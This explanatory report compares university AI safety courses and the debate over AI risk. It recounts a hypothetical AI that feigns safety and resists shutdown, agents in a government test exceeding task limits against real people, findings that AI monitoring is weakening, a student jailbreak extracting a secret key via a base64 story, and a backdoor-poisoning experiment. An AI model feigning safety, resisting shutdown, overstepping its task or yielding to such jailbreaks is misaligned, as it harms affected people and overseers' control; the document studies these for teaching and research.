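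The later overview partly meets the demand for threat models by giving at least one story for each category. In its story about rogue AI, a company trains a system until it passes every safety test. The system has only learned to appear safe, and once society depends on it, it protects itself from shutdown. The sequence is clear, but the story assumes that the system developed a goal of self-preservation and kept it through further training, which is the step a sceptic would most want explained.

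A different objection is that lawmakers shouldn't act on hypothetical dangers at all. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in a 2024 post whose title contrasts evidence with "existential angst". In a passage reproduced in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks, which he said were still largely "research questions and hypotheticals".

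Hendrycks and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They compared waiting for AI to cause harm with waiting to understand COVID-19 fully before acting, and pointed out that an AI needs only a few abilities, such as hacking, to be dangerous. They also cited an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. It comes from a 1984 report on aircraft, so it supports their case only by analogy. Their reply is strongest for harms that could become irreversible before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't establish which precautions are worth taking. Like Casado, Song and her co-authors used marginal risk as their measure, but they wanted new transparency and monitoring in the meantime, partly to produce the evidence that Casado found lacking.

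### Recent evidence on rogue AI

Some of that evidence now comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, the institute reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. An agent is monitorable to the extent that these checks can catch it doing something undesirable. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

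The findings support the first two premises of the power-seeking argument better than the third. Developers are giving agents longer tasks and more autonomy, and they can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. The institute acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. An agent can overstep its task without seeking power for itself, so the incident doesn't establish the third premise. But if monitoring keeps getting harder, people will be less likely to notice an agent that does seek power.

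## How does the course compare with other university teaching on AI safety?

AI safety was still a new university subject when Song and Hendrycks taught their course in spring 2024. Roger Grosse taught a course on AI alignment at the University of Toronto that winter, and believed it was only the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university. Three of the other four were less than six months old. It is unclear whether Grosse counted the Berkeley course, which ran at about the same time.

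### Two courses from the same year

The whole Toronto course was about alignment. In roughly the first half, Grosse covered idealised models of powerful AI, such as a planner that always finds the best way to reach its goal. Real systems will differ from these models, but researchers can say precisely how an ideal planner would behave, then change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds.

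The second half was about LLMs. Its topics included training from human feedback, keeping models harmless under attack, mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out how a network computes its answers), and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily check themselves). Students presented and discussed papers on topics with an established literature, and Grosse lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. The Berkeley title suggests that Song and Hendrycks spent more time on how LLMs work than on ideal planners.

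Berkeley's general course on language processing had very little about safety. UC Berkeley's *Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives a tentative schedule of 28 meetings for that fall. Students began with statistical language models, went on to translation and grammar, and reached LLMs in mid-October. One meeting was a panel on risks, harms and misuse, and another listed "impacts" after two technical topics. The class studied training from human feedback, which is also an alignment method, but as one of several ways to adapt a model. Song and Hendrycks put safety in the title of their course, so they presumably gave it much more time.

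### Song's course on LLM agents

In fall 2024, Song and Xinyun Chen of Google DeepMind led a free massive open online course (MOOC) on AI agents built on LLMs. Guests gave 11 of the 12 lectures, mostly on reasoning, software for building agents, and applications such as coding and robotics.

The last two lectures were about safety. Ben Mann of Anthropic spoke about measuring agents' abilities and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's capabilities. According to the lecture notes *Towards Building Safe & Trustworthy AI Agents*, Song gave the final lecture on 2 December. She covered agent safety and the proposal for evidence-based policy she had co-written that September.

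Safety took up about a sixth of the lectures but a larger share of the practical work. *LLM Agents MOOC*, a participant's account, describes a quiz for each lecture, a written article and three labs, two of them on attacking and defending models. The participant got GPT-4o-mini to reveal a secret key by telling it an absurd story about Bilbo Baggins and a wizard whose spells were in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. The participant concluded that attacking was easier than defending. This is one person's experience with a small model, but it is consistent with Song's claim a year earlier that attacks had advanced much faster than defences.

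The MOOC also had a hackathon, a contest to build software in a short period. According to *Your Compute to Win the LLM Agents MOOC Hackathon* (2024), it ran online and at Berkeley from 21 October to 17 December, with over $100,000 in prizes. It was open to students, researchers and working engineers, and safety was one of its five tracks. ACTION also announced a chat server for the lectures. Outsiders could watch lecture videos from the spring course, but people who joined the MOOC could also test their understanding, practise an attack and build something of their own.

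The agents course continued in 2025, and the notes on Song's lecture refer readers to lecture 12 of a fall 2025 edition. This suggests that the course still ended with safety, but it doesn't show how much the other lectures covered the subject.

### Harvard's research seminar

Harvard's CS 2881R is the best documented of the later safety courses. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part-time on alignment at OpenAI, first taught it in fall 2025. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he wrote that he planned to focus on measurement and scale. Researchers can usually improve on an objective once they can measure it, but safety often concerns worst cases, or behaviour such as cheating that is hard to define. Scale matters because a problem or a safeguard may get better or worse as AI systems grow.

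Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists 13 weekly meetings, on subjects from jailbreaks and deception to economic effects and military uses of AI. Barak limited enrollment to keep discussion possible and to control computing costs. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Around half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. Applicants had to replicate an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more broadly.

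The midterm project was also based on replication. Groups reproduced one of five published results and added a small change, such as a different model or dataset. For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four. They either extended a known result in the same way or took on an open question, then wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Barak reimbursed computing costs, up to about $500 for each final project, though most students spent much less.

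Rinberg favoured replication because reproducing a paper's main result is hard to do but easy for a grader to check. The required change also meant students had to do more than run an AI coding tool on existing code. He thought universities had a particular role in this work, because many safety papers report that a method worked, and academics can find out when it stops working.

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) summarizes 19 of about 23 final projects. One group followed up Anthropic's finding that models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. The group reproduced the effect in a small Llama model, which named the concept correctly 20% of the time, but the effect was fragile when they changed the prompt. The model was better at judging how strong the inserted concept was, with up to 70% accuracy.

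Another group studied how much poisoned training data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger called a Trojan in Introduction to ML Safety. They trained 175 copies of a Llama model at 16 levels of poisoning. The backdoor reached 50% activation when poisoned examples made up about 3.6% of the data. Near that threshold, the same training data produced a backdoor in some runs but not in others.

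In Harvard's official student evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 23 of the 35 students who rated the course overall called it excellent. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5, against 3.99 for the department. Feedback on students' work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Several students complained that the staff announced projects late and changed requirements at short notice. Rinberg agreed that the final projects, which began in early November and were due a month later, should start earlier. He also wanted to publish grading criteria sooner and give credit for the short experiments that groups presented each week.

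The balance between technical and other material was harder to settle. In *Call for suggestions*, a forum post from before the course, Barak planned for 80% of his course to be technical. A few weeks into the term, Barak (2025), in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, worried that students learned less when the lectures became too philosophical. Some students later asked for more technical lectures or problem sets. But Barak had designed the course to be broad, comparing it to a tasting menu, and wasn't sure he wanted to narrow it.

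### Other designs

CS120, which Stanford taught in the same term, placed less weight on original experiments. The syllabus (Stanford, 2025) includes weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings. A final project counts for a third of the grade and can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Another twelfth of the grade depends on how well students review two pieces of their peers' work. The subjects include fairness and mental health as well as jailbreaks and the oversight of advanced AI.

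The University of Chicago's spring 2026 course is closer to the Berkeley title because it covers both how LLMs work and how they go wrong. It has eight sessions on interpretability, five on alignment, four on agents and one for final presentations. Students must already understand the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, so the course starts at a point a foundations course might take several weeks to reach. In one exercise, "Roast or Toast", students either criticise a paper or propose an extension to it.

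| Course | Format | Subjects | Student work | Public materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley LLM course, spring 2024 | Lectures; other details unknown | LLM foundations and safety; balance unknown | Unknown | Lecture videos |
| Toronto, winter 2024 | Lectures and seminars | Idealised AI; alignment of LLMs | Paper presentations; other work unknown | Lecture notes |
| LLM Agents MOOC, fall 2024 | 12 lectures, 11 by guests | Building and using agents; two lectures on safety | Quizzes, article, three labs, hackathon | Lecture videos |
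| Harvard, fall 2025 | 13 weekly meetings | Technical safety, policy, effects on society | Replications, final project | Videos, lecture notes, student projects |
| Stanford, fall 2025 | 18 lectures, six by guests | Technical safety, fairness, governance | Quizzes, final project, peer reviews | Slides, some recordings |
| Chicago, spring 2026 | 18 sessions | Interpretability, alignment, agents | Quizzes, three assignments, research project | Schedule and reading list |

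### Guest speakers and a planned sequence

Guests can teach students about their own newest research, but a series of separate talks may not form a coherent course. Barak wanted to avoid a collection of visitors giving their "canned talks", so he didn't rely on guests for everything and tried to make each lecture fit with what the students had already seen.

Each week in Barak's course, students commented on the readings before class, which showed him what confused them, and a group ran a small experiment on the week's subject. For the meeting on jailbreaks, with guests Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic, a red team was to collect jailbreaks and a blue team was to study how a model responded when it reasoned for different lengths of time. Carlini also spoke on jailbreaks at Stanford that November, but as a stand-alone talk rather than as part of a planned sequence.

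Even so, guests ended up with a large role in the Harvard course. In September 2025, Barak expected to teach most of the lectures himself, but after the term Rinberg wrote that most had relied heavily on guests. The course is running again in fall 2026, and Barak's published notes (2026) show guests giving four of the first six lectures.

Students often named the guests as the best part of the course, though one found the lectures "hit or miss" depending on the speaker. Another thought the course accepted the AI industry's safety work "as gospel" and wanted far more time to question the speakers. This student also objected that publishing nearly every meeting on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion, but 27 of the 29 students who answered felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics.

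The criticism about industry is harder to dismiss. Barak acknowledged a potential conflict of interest and said that speakers from OpenAI were easier for him to get. By late September he had confirmed seven speakers from other organisations, but three worked for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. A guest-led course depends on whom the instructor knows, and many of the people a well-connected instructor would invite work for leading AI companies. For most universities, the more useful question is whether a similar course could work well without famous guests, and Rinberg believed it could.

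### Evidence of influence

The later courses cover many subjects from the Berkeley instructors' research, but this isn't evidence that the Berkeley course influenced them, because teachers who read the same papers would choose many of the same subjects. Stronger evidence would be a teacher's acknowledgment of using the Berkeley course's materials, a paper that began as its coursework, or a former student's statement that it led to a change of career.

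Teachers sometimes acknowledge what they reuse. For example, the Chicago course credits Stanford's CS336 for its website. Fields Academy's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* links to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. It doesn't list the Berkeley course, although the suggested readings include Hendrycks's textbook.

When Barak asked for ideas for the Harvard course, people recommended courses at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford, and nobody mentioned Berkeley's. Only a few people named any course, so the omission is weak evidence of how well known Berkeley's was. Barak also wrote that he had never been able to teach from someone else's material, so he was unlikely to reuse it. The known traces of the Berkeley course are listings in collections of resources, which show that someone thought it worth recommending but not that anyone taught from it.

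The idea for *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) came from a Stanford course that Diyi Yang taught in fall 2024, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Pairs of students drafted subsections as coursework, and some continued to revise the manuscript the next term. Harvard's students posted 11 articles on LessWrong as well as their final papers. No paper is known to have come out of the Berkeley course, but its assignments are also unknown, so the students may not have had to write one.

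A course's effect on careers takes longer to measure. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 63 students graduated from the Center for AI Safety's summer programme, links to their names and projects, and promises follow-up surveys on the longer-term effects. At Harvard, 18 of 32 students said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". These were intentions at the end of term, and many of the students were probably interested in the field already, since they had competed for a place. There is no similar information about the Berkeley students.

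There is better evidence that the instructors' research has reached other classrooms. Their paper *Representation Engineering* is on Harvard's reading list for its meeting on deception, though Barak could easily have known the paper without having heard of their course.
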